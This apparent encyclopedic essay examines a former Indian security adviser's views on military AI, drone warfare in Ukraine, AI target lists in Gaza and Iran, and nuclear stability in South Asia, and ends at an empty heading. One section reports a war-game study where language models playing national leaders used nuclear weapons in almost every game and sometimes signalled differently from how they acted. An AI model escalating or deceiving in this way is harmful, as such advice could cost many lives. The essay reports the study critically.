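# M. K. Narayanan on military AI, autonomous weapons and strategic stability

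## Who is M. K. Narayanan, and what has he written about AI and war?

Mayankodu Kelath Narayanan, born in 1934, is a retired Indian police officer who twice headed the Intelligence Bureau, India's domestic intelligence agency, and served as National Security Adviser from 2005 to 2010. Since leaving office he has commented on security and technology, mainly in the newspaper The Hindu. His working life ended before armed forces made much use of artificial intelligence (AI). They now use it to sort surveillance video, recommend targets and guide drones that have lost contact with their operators. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine the first conflict in which both sides systematically used AI for military purposes. In *The First AI War*, Pradhan (2026) gives that title to the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026. In May 2025, between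 the starts of those two wars, India struck Pakistani territory in Operation Sindoor, and the two countries then fought for four days.

### Career and interests

Narayanan directed the Intelligence Bureau from April 1987 to December 1989, and again from January 1991 to February 1992. The Bureau relied more on informants and watchers than on satellites. In his lecture *National Security and Role of Technical Intelligence*, Narayanan (2013) described the technical wings of the Bureau and of its foreign counterpart, the Research and Analysis Wing, as "of a much lower order" than those of the specialised agencies. That background probably helps explain his preference for human sources throughout the lecture.

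As National Security Adviser from January 2005 to January 2010, Narayanan dealt with the whole intelligence system. The National Technical Research Organisation (NTRO) had been created in 2004 to collect signals, imagery and missile data for all the other agencies. Nine years later, Narayanan said it was still unclear whether the NTRO had succeeded and that its progress had been "much too slow" for the pace of the technology. He had been adviser for five of those nine years, so he was partly judging his own time in office. Gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, also during his term. He later described that assault and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the start of a trend of "apocalyptic terrorism".

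He then became Governor of West Bengal, a largely ceremonial post that he held until June 2014, and he gave the 2013 lecture while in office. He later chaired CyQureX, a cyber security venture, but no longer does. Cyberattack is one of his main themes, and such companies do better when governments and firms fear it. The chairmanship therefore gave him a commercial interest in the subject while he held it, though this is not evidence that his warnings are wrong.

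### Drones, decision support and autonomous weapons

Arguments about AI in war often run together machines that leave very different jobs to people.

A remotely piloted drone is flown by a crew on the ground and does not require AI. With the American Predator and its larger successor, the Reaper, for example, a pilot flies the aircraft over a satellite link, a second operator watches the video, and a person decides whether to fire.

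A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people, who formally make the decision. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017, initially to have software pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes how decision-support systems determine which data count, which patterns take priority and how options appear to a commander. The commander still chooses, but from a list the software has drawn up, and may have no practical way to see what it left out. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough, makes this worse.

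An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The Israeli Harpy is an old and fairly simple example. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles, searches for radar signals and dives into a transmitter that matches its programming. The Harpy is also a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until a target is found and then destroys itself in hitting it. Many loitering munitions are not autonomous weapons in this sense, because they send video back to an operator who picks the target.

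A drone's appearance therefore reveals very little about whether it is autonomous. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes how jamming in Ukraine pushed both sides first to steer drones through fibre-optic cable and then towards AI targeting, which lets a drone identify and strike with minimal human intervention. If an operator marks a particular tank and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it after the radio link fails, a person has still selected the target. But the same drone becomes an autonomous weapon for the last minute of its flight if the software searches for a tank to attack once the link fails.

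These distinctions matter for human control, which requires that a person understands, decides on and can stop a use of force. A Reaper crew can meet all three conditions, at least when the intelligence behind the strike is sound. A Harpy crew decides on the launch but not on the particular radar. With decision support, an officer may decide on a strike and be able to stop it without understanding why the software chose that building. The Statesman's *AI Warfare* places the moral line at full autonomy. It argues that AI under human supervision may still fit the just war tradition, with its rules of proportionality and discrimination, but that fully autonomous weapons erode the judgement on which those rules depend. That line is probably too generous to decision support, because supervision that consists of approving a list also involves only weak judgement.

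### The 2013 lecture

Narayanan gave his fullest early statement on machines and security in a lecture on 30 August 2013, at the golden jubilee of the Aviation Research Centre in New Delhi. India had set up the Centre, a secret air reconnaissance agency, after its 1962 war with China. His argument about dependence on machines applies to AI with little change, though the lecture does not mention AI and predates most of the military competition in it. CAPSS traces that competition through the American Third Offset Strategy of 2014, a plan to keep a technological lead, and China's 2019 doctrine of "intelligentised" warfare.

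Narayanan first made the case for technology, saying that intelligence gathering, analysis and dissemination had all become highly dependent on it. Drones with advanced sensors, he said, supplied a mass of data that no other means could provide. Analysts used social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom, to predict disorder or terrorist attacks. They had also begun to search "big data" for patterns that appear only in very large bodies of information.

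Supporters of that last method, he said, believe that big data can show what is happening but possibly not why, and that this is enough for most intelligence work. The analyst stops looking for causes and acts on the fact that two things tend to occur together. A modern decision-support system finds targets in a similar way. It learns which features went with targets in past data and searches for the same features in new data.

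Narayanan gave no figures, but a hypothetical example shows the trouble with acting on association. Suppose software screens a million people, 100 of whom are militants, and correctly classifies 99 per cent of the militants and 99 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 99 militants and 9,999 people who are not militants, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right. To throw out many of the false leads, an analyst needs to know why each person was flagged, and the association alone doesn't explain that.

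The second half of the lecture covers the limits of technical collection. Satellites cannot readily see what happens inside a well-protected installation. Technical collection is expensive and goes out of date, and an adversary can often counter it more easily than a human source. The data are "often messy" and hard to fit into a pattern. When too many agencies collect at once, the overload "clouds rather than clarifies perception". Narayanan concluded that technology cannot substitute for human intelligence, that excessive dependence on it can be counterproductive, and that agencies need to combine the two.

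Concern about overload led him to ask whether there should be a single technical agency, like America's National Security Agency or Britain's GCHQ, but he left the question open. A single agency would save money and staff and remove the bias of the individual services, but he also saw a strong case for some duplication. The armed forces had their own Defence Intelligence Agency, and he suggested that the Aviation Research Centre could do similar work on the civilian side if the government detached it from the Research and Analysis Wing. Military software involves the same trade-off, because a second system built on different data can expose errors in the first but also gives people more to read.

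Narayanan's main example from war was the American campaign of Predator and Reaper drone attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq. He called the attacks "spectacularly successful" and credited their success to satellite imagery, positioning systems, precision-guided munitions and, "most important", human intelligence, which he said supplied all the important targeting information.

He cited nothing for this, and it is too strong. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, said in 2014 that the United States killed people on the basis of metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Some strikes therefore relied heavily on the sort of pattern analysis that the lecture treats as an aid to human sources, so the drone campaign is weaker evidence for the value of human intelligence than he suggested. This doesn't refute his general point, because the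 lack of a source on the ground does the most damage when a strike is chosen from phone records.

The only armed machines in the lecture are remotely piloted, and software is described as informing analysts. The lecture does not distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems or remotely piloted drones, and it does not mention the possibility that a machine might itself choose whom to attack.

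He was more alarmed about cyberattack, which he ranked as the most threatening of the century's evolving challenges. He said cyberspace looked set to become the fifth domain of warfare, after land, sea, air and space. The idea was not new in 2013, since the Pentagon had treated cyberspace as a domain of operations since 2011. His more distinctive claims were that there would "henceforth, be no such thing as peacetime" and that nuclear and missile forces were among the most vulnerable targets, a worry that bears on deterrence.

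### From cyberattack to AI

TechGraph's undated news report *M.K. Narayanan* covers further remarks he made on cyber security after leaving the adviser's post. He called for stronger offensive and defensive capabilities and said that India was among the five countries most affected by complex cyberattacks. He also gave reasons to expect more attacks. Indians were using Aadhaar, the national biometric identity scheme, for more purposes, while it was becoming easier to hide one's identity online, and malicious code could be bought and repurposed once it was on the open market. The 2013 lecture had focused on governments entering cyber warfare, but the resale of code suggests a wider set of attackers, because buyers don't need the original author's skill or money.

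Narayanan gave a keynote on future war at the Synergia Conclave, a security conference, in October 2019. On 18 March 2024, shortly before India's general election began, The Hindu published his column "Many elections, AI's dark dimension". The headline links AI's dangers to politics rather than the battlefield.

Two later articles in The Hindu, published on 13 August 2024 and 24 July 2025, cover AI, cyberattacks and changing warfare. Two digests for civil-service candidates summarize them: Gokulam Seek IAS's *Disinformation, AI and 'cyber chakravyuh'* and Vision IAS's *The reality of the changing dimensions of warfare* (2025). Neither digest names an author, so neither is evidence of what Narayanan thinks.

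### How much weight his judgement bears

A newspaper column by a former official is expert testimony, the judgement of someone who has read secret reports and sat in on decisions. It usually runs to about a thousand words and gives no data that a reader could check. Narayanan's speeches are similar. In 2013 he said that an 80 per cent rise in infiltration into Kashmir "has been reported", without saying who reported it or what the starting number was. The claim in the TechGraph report that India ranked among the five worst-affected countries also has no source or measure.

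Such testimony is most useful on how institutions behave, including why agencies hoard information, how too much data can leave an analyst knowing less, and what a new organisation fails to deliver. It is less reliable as a forecast. In the same lecture he said it was clear that India would become "a prime target" once American forces left Afghanistan. After they left in August 2021, the Taliban government sought closer ties with Delhi, and India restored its embassy in Kabul in October 2025. He was more accurate about Pakistan, which he expected to keep using militant groups against India. The Indian government gave this as its reason for Operation Sindoor, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir in April 2025, though Pakistan denied any part in the attack.

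## How does he read the use of AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and is he right?

No statement on AI in Ukraine or Gaza can be clearly attributed to Narayanan. The closest is an article in The Hindu of 24 July 2025, but the two digests of it, both from coaching sites for civil-service candidates, do not name the author. According to the Vision IAS digest, drones play a vital role in modern conflict by gathering intelligence and making precision strikes. PWOnlyIAS makes the stronger claim that conflicts such as Ukraine's are "fundamentally battles of automation". Neither digest mentions Gaza. In his 2013 lecture, Narayanan made two general claims that can be tested against later wars: human sources supply the information that matters most for targeting, and excessive dependence on technical collection can be counterproductive.

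### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Estimates from 2025 attribute 70 to 80 per cent of the casualties in Ukraine to drones, so the article is right about their importance. Its claims about automation are weaker, because most of these drones are small first-person-view models that a pilot steers by hand, watching the onboard camera's video through goggles.

The pressure to automate comes from jamming. A jammer drowns the pilot's radio signal in noise, and it works best when the drone is near the jammer and far from the pilot. Hills and buildings also block the signal when the drone flies low. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot is taking aim.

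In an attack with AI guidance, people still find and choose the target. For example, a reconnaissance crew spots a truck behind a tree line and passes its position to an attack crew. The pilot flies the drone towards it by video, recognises the truck and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then compares each new camera frame with the marked image to work out where the truck has moved. If the truck drifts to the left of the picture, the autopilot turns left until it is central again, making such corrections many times a second. This guidance doesn't need a radio link, so if a jammer cuts the connection, the drone keeps closing on the truck and explodes when it hits.

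The crews have found the target, judged it to be military and decided to attack it, so the machine only steers. But they can no longer stop the attack if the soldiers in the truck climb out to surrender, or if smoke hides the truck and the tracker switches to an ambulance beside it. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds, and human control is incomplete during that time.

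The Kautilya School of Public Policy, citing a 2024 Reuters report, says "dozens" of Ukrainian systems let small attack drones find and engage targets without human pilots. Reuters made the weaker claim that the systems help drones reach their targets without a pilot. A person may still have chosen the target.

Even the modest version could help an army a lot. Max Makarchuk of Brave1, Ukraine's state agency for defence technology, told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of their first-person-view drones, while new pilots hit with as few as 10 per cent. He expected AI guidance to raise the rate to about 80 per cent. At that rate, a new pilot would need an average of 1.25 drones per hit instead of as many as ten. The 80 per cent figure was a forecast from an agency that promotes the technology, and results at the front may well be lower.

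It is hard to establish how common such drones are. IBTimes India says that about 5 per cent of Ukraine's arsenal is AI-enabled, without giving a source. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion agreed to supply 33,000 AI guidance kits, enough for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million first-person-view drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other firms make similar kits, and the share has probably risen since, but the phrase "battles of automation" was an exaggeration in July 2025.

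### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones smuggled into Russia and carried close to the airfields in lorries. Gateway House's *Drones are the game-changer* (2025) says the drones incapacitated 41 aircraft. That number comes from Ukrainian sources, according to The Sunday Guardian's *Operation Spiderweb*. Russia's Defence Ministry admitted attacks in the Murmansk and Irkutsk regions but claimed minimal damage, which satellite images contradict. American officials told Reuters a few days later that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. The American estimate is probably the best of the three, since the United States has its own satellites and had less reason than Russia or Ukraine to misstate the damage.

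Kumar (2026) treats the operation as a lesson in Ukraine's use of autonomous drones, but people did most of the flying. President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones had its own operator. The operators worked remotely over Russian mobile phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost the signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a target that people had already designated. It did not say how many drones did this. Singh (2025) is suitably careful in *Spider Web*, writing only that AI "likely" assisted the targeting.

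Parked bombers are also easy for software to recognise because they are large, stay still and look much alike, so a program can learn their shape beforehand. Finding a camouflaged gun in a wood is far harder. The raid worked mainly because the SBU got the drones to the airfields inside the lorries, past defences that Russia had built against attack from outside.

### Target lists in Gaza

MP-IDSA's *Force Multipliers* treats both Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for autonomous weapons, but Israel's best-known AI tools in Gaza are decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender recommends people. Business Standard describes them as layers of a larger system that turns raw data into bombing targets. Another layer, Fire Factory, proposes which aircraft should attack which target and when.

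Lavender's developers trained it on data about people the army already believed to be militants. The software then used municipal data and intercepted signals to compare the rest of Gaza's population with them, and gave each person a score for how likely he was to be a militant. Officers chose the score above which a name went on the list. A lower cut-off produced more targets and, other things being equal, a larger share of mistakes.

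The best-known figures come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, which published them with its Hebrew partner Local Call on 3 April 2024. The report rests on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers (Prasad, 2024), whom +972 did not name. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. After a check of several hundred names found it right about 90 per cent of the time, the army let officers rely on it widely. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

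Israel disputes this. The army says it does not "employ AI to autonomously select targets for attack" (quoted in Tiwari 2026). It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Tiwari goes too far in reading the quoted statement as a denial that the army uses such tools at all, because the army itself publicised the Gospel in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. The denial of autonomous selection also does not address the main charge. The six officers agreed that a person approved each target but said the approval meant very little.

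If 37,000 people were on the list and a tenth of them did not belong there, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. The 37,000 is a maximum, and the army did not bomb everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The figure also leaves out bystanders. The army attacked many of the marked men at home, and two of the officers said it had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant.

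A longer check was feasible. Ten minutes a name would have taken about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers could have worked through in 16 days. But confirming that the target is a man cannot expose a male teacher or policeman whom the software has mistaken for a militant. Even with more time, an officer would need evidence that Lavender had not already used, such as information from a human source, to catch that mistake.

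Automation bias probably explains some of the haste. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border after its software classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and trusted the classification, and both airmen died. But the Israeli officers described haste that was more deliberate, because their superiors had approved the reliance on Lavender and wanted more targets. Training can teach people to doubt a machine, but it helps much less when commanders reward speed.

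On this evidence, Narayanan was wrong about where targeting information comes from, at least as a general rule. Pattern analysis produced most of Lavender's names, as it had produced some of the American drone targets that he credited to human intelligence. His warning about dependence on technical collection is better supported. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* notes that Israel's technology-heavy defences on the Gaza border failed when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, resigned in 2024 over its failure to warn of the attack. In 2021 he had written a book, under the name Brigadier Y.S., that Business Standard describes as proposing to hand much of the detail of military planning to machines.

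Technology was only part of that failure, however. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability.

### The 2026 war on Iran

*Algorithms of War* (2024), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, warned that wartime practices in Gaza would spread to other battlefields through "gradual toleration", the arms trade and military aid. The war on Iran began just over two years later, but the United States had been developing its own targeting software since 2017 and did not need Israel's example.

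Pradhan writes that the opening strikes targeted Iran's senior leaders, command centres and nuclear sites. According to press reports, the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, or about one every 48 seconds. Military staffs prepare the first day of an air campaign well in advance, and officers had probably approved most of those targets before the first aircraft took off, so the strike rate is poor evidence of how fast AI now picks targets. AI probably mattered more in the following days, when planners had to find new targets and assess what they had already hit.

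There is good evidence that the Americans used AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March 2026 that AI tools were sifting large amounts of data in seconds and that people made the final decisions on what to shoot. The Washington Post reported that the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and used Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. This is decision support, as in Gaza. Prerana Joshi of the British defence think tank RUSI points out in its *Iran war heralds era of AI-powered bombing quicker than ‘speed of thought’* (2026) that armed forces also use AI for logistics, training and maintenance, so a count of strikes measures only part of AI's effect.

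On the first day, 28 February, a strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The planners had apparently used old data that still showed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base.

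No public finding establishes that AI selected the school. An outdated database entry can mislead planners who use no AI, as happened in 1999 when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. AI could still make such errors more frequent. Software that treats an outdated entry as true will pass it on with the rest of the target list, and the faster the list grows, the less time anyone has to compare each building with a recent photograph.

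### Do drones and AI change who wins?

In a speech quoted in War Room, Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, called the arrival of AI weapons the "Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Many soldiers and military historians consider these weapons less significant. A commentary in Deccan Herald argues that technology cannot win a war unless armed forces build it into their doctrine and tactics. According to the commentary, drones produced a stalemate in Ukraine by substituting for the aircraft, tanks and artillery that the country lacked.

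A drone can destroy a tank but cannot hold a village. Taking one requires engineers to clear the mines, artillery to suppress the enemy's guns and drone crews, and infantry to arrive before the defenders recover. The political scientist Stephen Biddle found in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that tank losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the world wars, and argued that troops who disperse and dig in can still survive modern weapons.

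CSIS's *How to Think About Modern Warfare* (2025) replies that war sometimes changes gradually but is now changing too fast for a purely evolutionary account. Biddle's figures also come from before drones did most of the killing. By 2025 drones could watch and attack vehicles many kilometres behind the front, so an army that massed its tanks in the traditional way would probably lose them before the assault began. Ordinary military skill includes knowing how to concentrate force, and drones have made some of that knowledge dangerous to apply. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) argues that the United States and NATO, whose forces are well trained by most standards, now need Ukraine's expertise because their own research and procurement are too slow.

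The reply shows that armies have to fight differently, but not that drones or AI can win a war by themselves, and so far they have not. After years of drone warfare, neither Russia nor Ukraine had made a decisive breakthrough. Israel could draw up targets far faster than in any earlier war in Gaza, but Hamas still controlled part of the territory when the ceasefire of October 2025 began.

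## Does AI make deterrence and nuclear peace less stable?

Narayanan has said that AI could upset the balance of power and, separately, that nuclear war is a danger, but he has not argued that one leads to the other. Both points appear in *Future of Security* (2019), a summary of his keynote that October by the event's organiser, Synergia Foundation. He thought the traditional nuclear powers had developed many safeguards, and that the real danger came from "rogue nuclear states like North Korea and Iran" and from non-state groups that might obtain a device. The summary's reference to Iran's arsenal is wrong, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. ThePrint also covered the speech and reports that he expected threats in outer space to replace those from nuclear proliferation.

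He came closer to an argument in *The Explosion of Digital Uncertainty*, a signed essay published by the Michael Dukakis Institute in late 2023. It describes a new kind of arms race over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, and warns that such systems could make unpredictable and uncontrollable decisions. Discussing the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Narayanan cites unnamed experts to say that Hamas apparently distorted the information flowing into Israeli AI systems, and he concludes that over-dependence on AI could be catastrophic. The essay doesn't discuss Israel's later use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, or apply any of these points to nuclear weapons. In November 2025 he called a third world war a serious possibility and urged India to show "needful restraint" in the Indo-Pacific, but Ashwin BM's account, *Indian strategists come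 together to dissect war risks*, does not mention AI.

The missing steps have to come from other people's work on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making a potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear rivals, that expected loss depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have this capability, neither gains much by attacking first. The result is strategic stability, in which the rivals have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for more arms.

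### Less time to decide

A ballistic missile fired from Pakistan would take roughly 5 to 10 minutes to reach Delhi, and one fired from western China would take perhaps 10 to 15. American and Russian leaders would have about 30 minutes' notice of an attack by each other's land-based missiles.

On its own, faster analysis gives a leader more time to think. Suppose a missile will land seven minutes after launch. If detection and analysis take two minutes, briefing the prime minister takes two more, and sending the order and launching take another two, the prime minister has one minute to decide. Software that cut detection and analysis to a few seconds would give him almost three.

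The danger comes when both sides also speed up their attacks. A commander with AI planning tools can strike more airfields and radars in the first hour of a war, which leaves the other government less time to find out what happened, call its rival or restrain its own officers. If its leaders expect to lose their weapons by waiting, they may give officers permission to launch in advance, or let a machine start the response. The former Indian ambassador Sujan Chinoy made the general point that decision time is shrinking at a security forum in Beijing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). Asia Times' *AI shrinking the margin for nuclear error in South Asia* draws the same lesson from the war on Iran. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so that war is evidence of faster targeting, not of how nuclear rivals act under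 the same pressure.

A closer example is India's accidental launch of an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile on 9 March 2022. The missile flew for about seven minutes and crashed some 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. Pakistan's air force tracked it and did not fire back. The two countries were not in a crisis, which made restraint easier, but people still had to decide that a single missile was probably not the start of a war.

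### Finding missiles and submarines

Pakistan carries most of its land-based nuclear missiles on trucks. India also has mobile launchers, and at least two submarines that carry nuclear missiles. To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to find it, recognise it, keep track of it and hit it before it moves. AI helps most with recognition and tracking, because software can search satellite and drone images for the shape of a launcher much faster than analysts. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* (2018) warned that AI, together with the spread of satellite and drone sensors, might let countries find and threaten each other's nuclear forces.

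This has physical limits. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in half an hour. If that much time passes between the last image and the impact, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads narrow the search. Cutting the delay to ten minutes shrinks the circle to about 140 square kilometres. AI can't cut the delay much further, because the attacking missile's flight takes up most of the ten minutes.

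The attacker also needs to destroy nearly the whole force. If the force has 50 launchers and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 50 only about once in 200 attempts, and on average five would survive. With a 99 per cent chance against each launcher, the attacker would destroy them all about 60 per cent of the time. A small improvement in detection can therefore matter a great deal once detection is very good. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which is doubtful because one type of decoy might fool the software everywhere, or one intercepted radio network might reveal every launcher.

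Submarines are harder to find because seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so searchers rely mainly on sound. AI can pick out a faint engine noise from hours of recordings, but only if the searching navy has underwater microphones in the right place. There is no public evidence that China or Pakistan can track India's submarines continuously.

Fear of detection can make deterrence less stable even where detection is poor. Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first, partly to stop a larger Indian army. A Pakistani commander who believed India could find most of his launchers would have reason to disperse them early with warheads fitted, or to fire them before he lost them. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn argued in an editorial that the mere possibility of an Indian policy of pre-emption could prolong the arms race and lower the threshold for nuclear war. Better Indian surveillance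 would make pre-emption look more practical, whatever India intended.

### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning.

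Better software would probably make fewer such mistakes, but an officer might find the remaining ones harder to doubt. This automation bias led the Patriot crew to shoot down a British aircraft in 2003. If a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once a century, there will be 100 false alarms for every true one, and an officer who believes every alarm will be wrong about 99 per cent of the time. During a crisis a real attack is more likely, so people have better grounds for believing the machine, but that is also when a mistake would do the most harm.

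Training makes the problem worse because no nuclear-armed state has ever launched a nuclear attack on another, so developers have no real examples to use and must rely on missile tests and simulations. An enemy, or a third party that wanted a war, could also feed the system false signals. Narayanan describes this kind of danger in his account of Hamas deceiving Israeli AI. His example is weak, since Israeli officers had themselves dismissed the Hamas plan, but the possibility of such deception is serious for nuclear warning.

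### Attacks on systems with two uses

China's DF-26 missile can reach India and carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. According to the Arms Control Association's *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, China mixes its conventional and nuclear forces partly to deter the United States, which must worry that a strike on a shared site would look like a nuclear attack. India would face the same problem in a war with China.

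Suppose Chinese missiles hit Indian airfields with conventional warheads. Indian targeting software traces them to a DF-26 brigade, and Indian officers approve a conventional strike on its launchers and command post. Some of those launchers hold nuclear missiles, or the command post also passes on nuclear orders. Chinese leaders see part of their nuclear force disappear and lose contact with another part. They can't tell whether India meant to disarm them, so they put the remaining nuclear forces on alert. India detects the alert and must consider whether a nuclear attack is coming.

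All of this could happen without AI, but AI could speed up the sequence and make the first mistake more likely. Software may recognise a launcher without being able to tell which warhead it carries, and officers working through a long target list may not check. There is a similar risk with Pakistan. During Operation Sindoor, India struck the Nur Khan air base, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

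Cyberattacks add further ambiguity, because a spy copying data from a command network may break in by the same route as a saboteur planning to shut it down. *Can Pakistan-India nuclear deterrence hold?*, a Pakistani analysis from Asia News Network, counts cyberattacks among the non-nuclear means that can have strategic effects. CSIS's *Redefining Deterrence* warns that integrating AI, cyber and space systems into nuclear command creates new vulnerabilities. Narayanan's 2013 warning about cyberattacks on nuclear forces therefore holds up well, though he did not explain how an intrusion might lead to a nuclear launch.

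### Why India can afford to wait

In 1998, India adopted a policy of no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, according to The Caravan's *No-First-Use Is a Useful Commitment to Make*. The official doctrine of 2003 made an exception for chemical and biological attacks, and in 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that future policy would depend on circumstances. China has declared a no-first-use policy since 1964, but Pakistan has not declared one.

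A country that keeps to this policy gains very little from launching quickly. An attacker who expects to lose several cities is no better off if the missiles arrive tomorrow instead of in ten minutes. The country needs enough weapons to survive an attack, along with someone authorised to use them and a way to send the order. In *The Challenge of Nuclear Modernization*, the political scientist Basrur describes the standard idea of minimum deterrence as the ability to withstand a first strike and still do unacceptable damage, which does not require large or highly sophisticated forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had about 180 warheads in January 2025, so about 18 would remain if an attack destroyed 90 per cent of them.

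Launching on warning would save more of India's weapons, but it would also turn a false alarm into an Indian nuclear attack. If the missiles can survive a strike, Indian leaders can wait for an explosion to confirm the alarm. The 2003 doctrine also provides for alternative chains of command, so killing the prime minister would not prevent retaliation. Pakistan has more to lose by waiting because it may need to use its weapons first. The Diplomat's *South Asia’s Nuclear Dilemma in the Age of the Intelligent Bomb* (2023) is therefore right that AI's effect will depend largely on what each state thinks its nuclear weapons are for.

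Indian strategists have disagreed about whether to rule out automatic launch. In May 2023 Prakash Menon, a retired lieutenant general, urged India to declare that AI would not launch its nuclear weapons autonomously. Karnad (2023), in *A lot of Twaddle about AI and nuclear weapons, tacnukes*, called this foolish and dangerous because AI was still in its formative stage. He took Menon to be renouncing AI throughout the nuclear forces, but judging by its title, Menon's article proposed much less. Karnad's case for keeping options open is reasonable for surveillance or maintenance but weak for launch, because India's policy leaves time for a human to decide.

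### Language models in a simulated crisis

McCauley (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, expects AI to affect how leaders decide to go to war as well as how armed forces fight. Leaders might ask a language model for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how such models behave by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

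On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more severe than the model had chosen.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model conceded or surrendered, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When one side used a tactical weapon, the other backed down no more than a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which fits the worry about shrinking decision time.

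This is weak evidence about what governments would do. No human players took the same roles in the same games, so the results can't show that the models were more likely to escalate than people. The sample was small, the states were fictional, and newer models have since replaced the three tested. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, since the only penalty was losing the game. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that a language model will be as reluctant as people to use nuclear weapons, and to test any model before a leader relies on its advice.

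### How surveillance could calm a crisis

Governments sometimes prepare for war because they wrongly think the other side is doing so. In 1990, during a crisis over Kashmir, American military attachés visited forward areas in India and Pakistan and found no preparations for an imminent attack. American diplomats used the findings to reassure both governments. AI could help make such checks daily by comparing new satellite images with old ones and showing that tanks were still in their depots and missile launchers in their garrisons. India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni Harish, said in November 2026 that AI analysis and satellite imagery could help the organisation anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

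Better warning could also prevent false alarms. If a radar and an infrared satellite each report a missile by mistake once in 1,000 observations, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time once in a million observations. The benefit shrinks if one program interprets both sets of data, because a fault in that program can produce the same error in both.

Optimists can also point to how leaders have behaved. Carnegie Endowment (2026) examined the crises between India and Pakistan from 1999 to 2025 and found that both leaderships were significantly more restrained in their nuclear rhetoric and actions than is commonly recognised. Accounts that assume South Asia is already on the brink of nuclear war may therefore overstate how easily AI could cause one. But restraint depends on leaders having time to decide and believing that their weapons would survive an attack, and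 AI could weaken both.

Satellite images can reassure a government, but they can also help its rival find targets. Surveillance is most likely to calm a crisis when each side is confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, because being seen is then not very dangerous. Pakistan has less reason for that confidence than China, which has far more warheads and much more territory to hide them in. AI is therefore probably a greater threat to stability between India and Pakistan than between India and China, although China's mixing of nuclear and conventional missile forces is a serious exception.

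### Promises of human control

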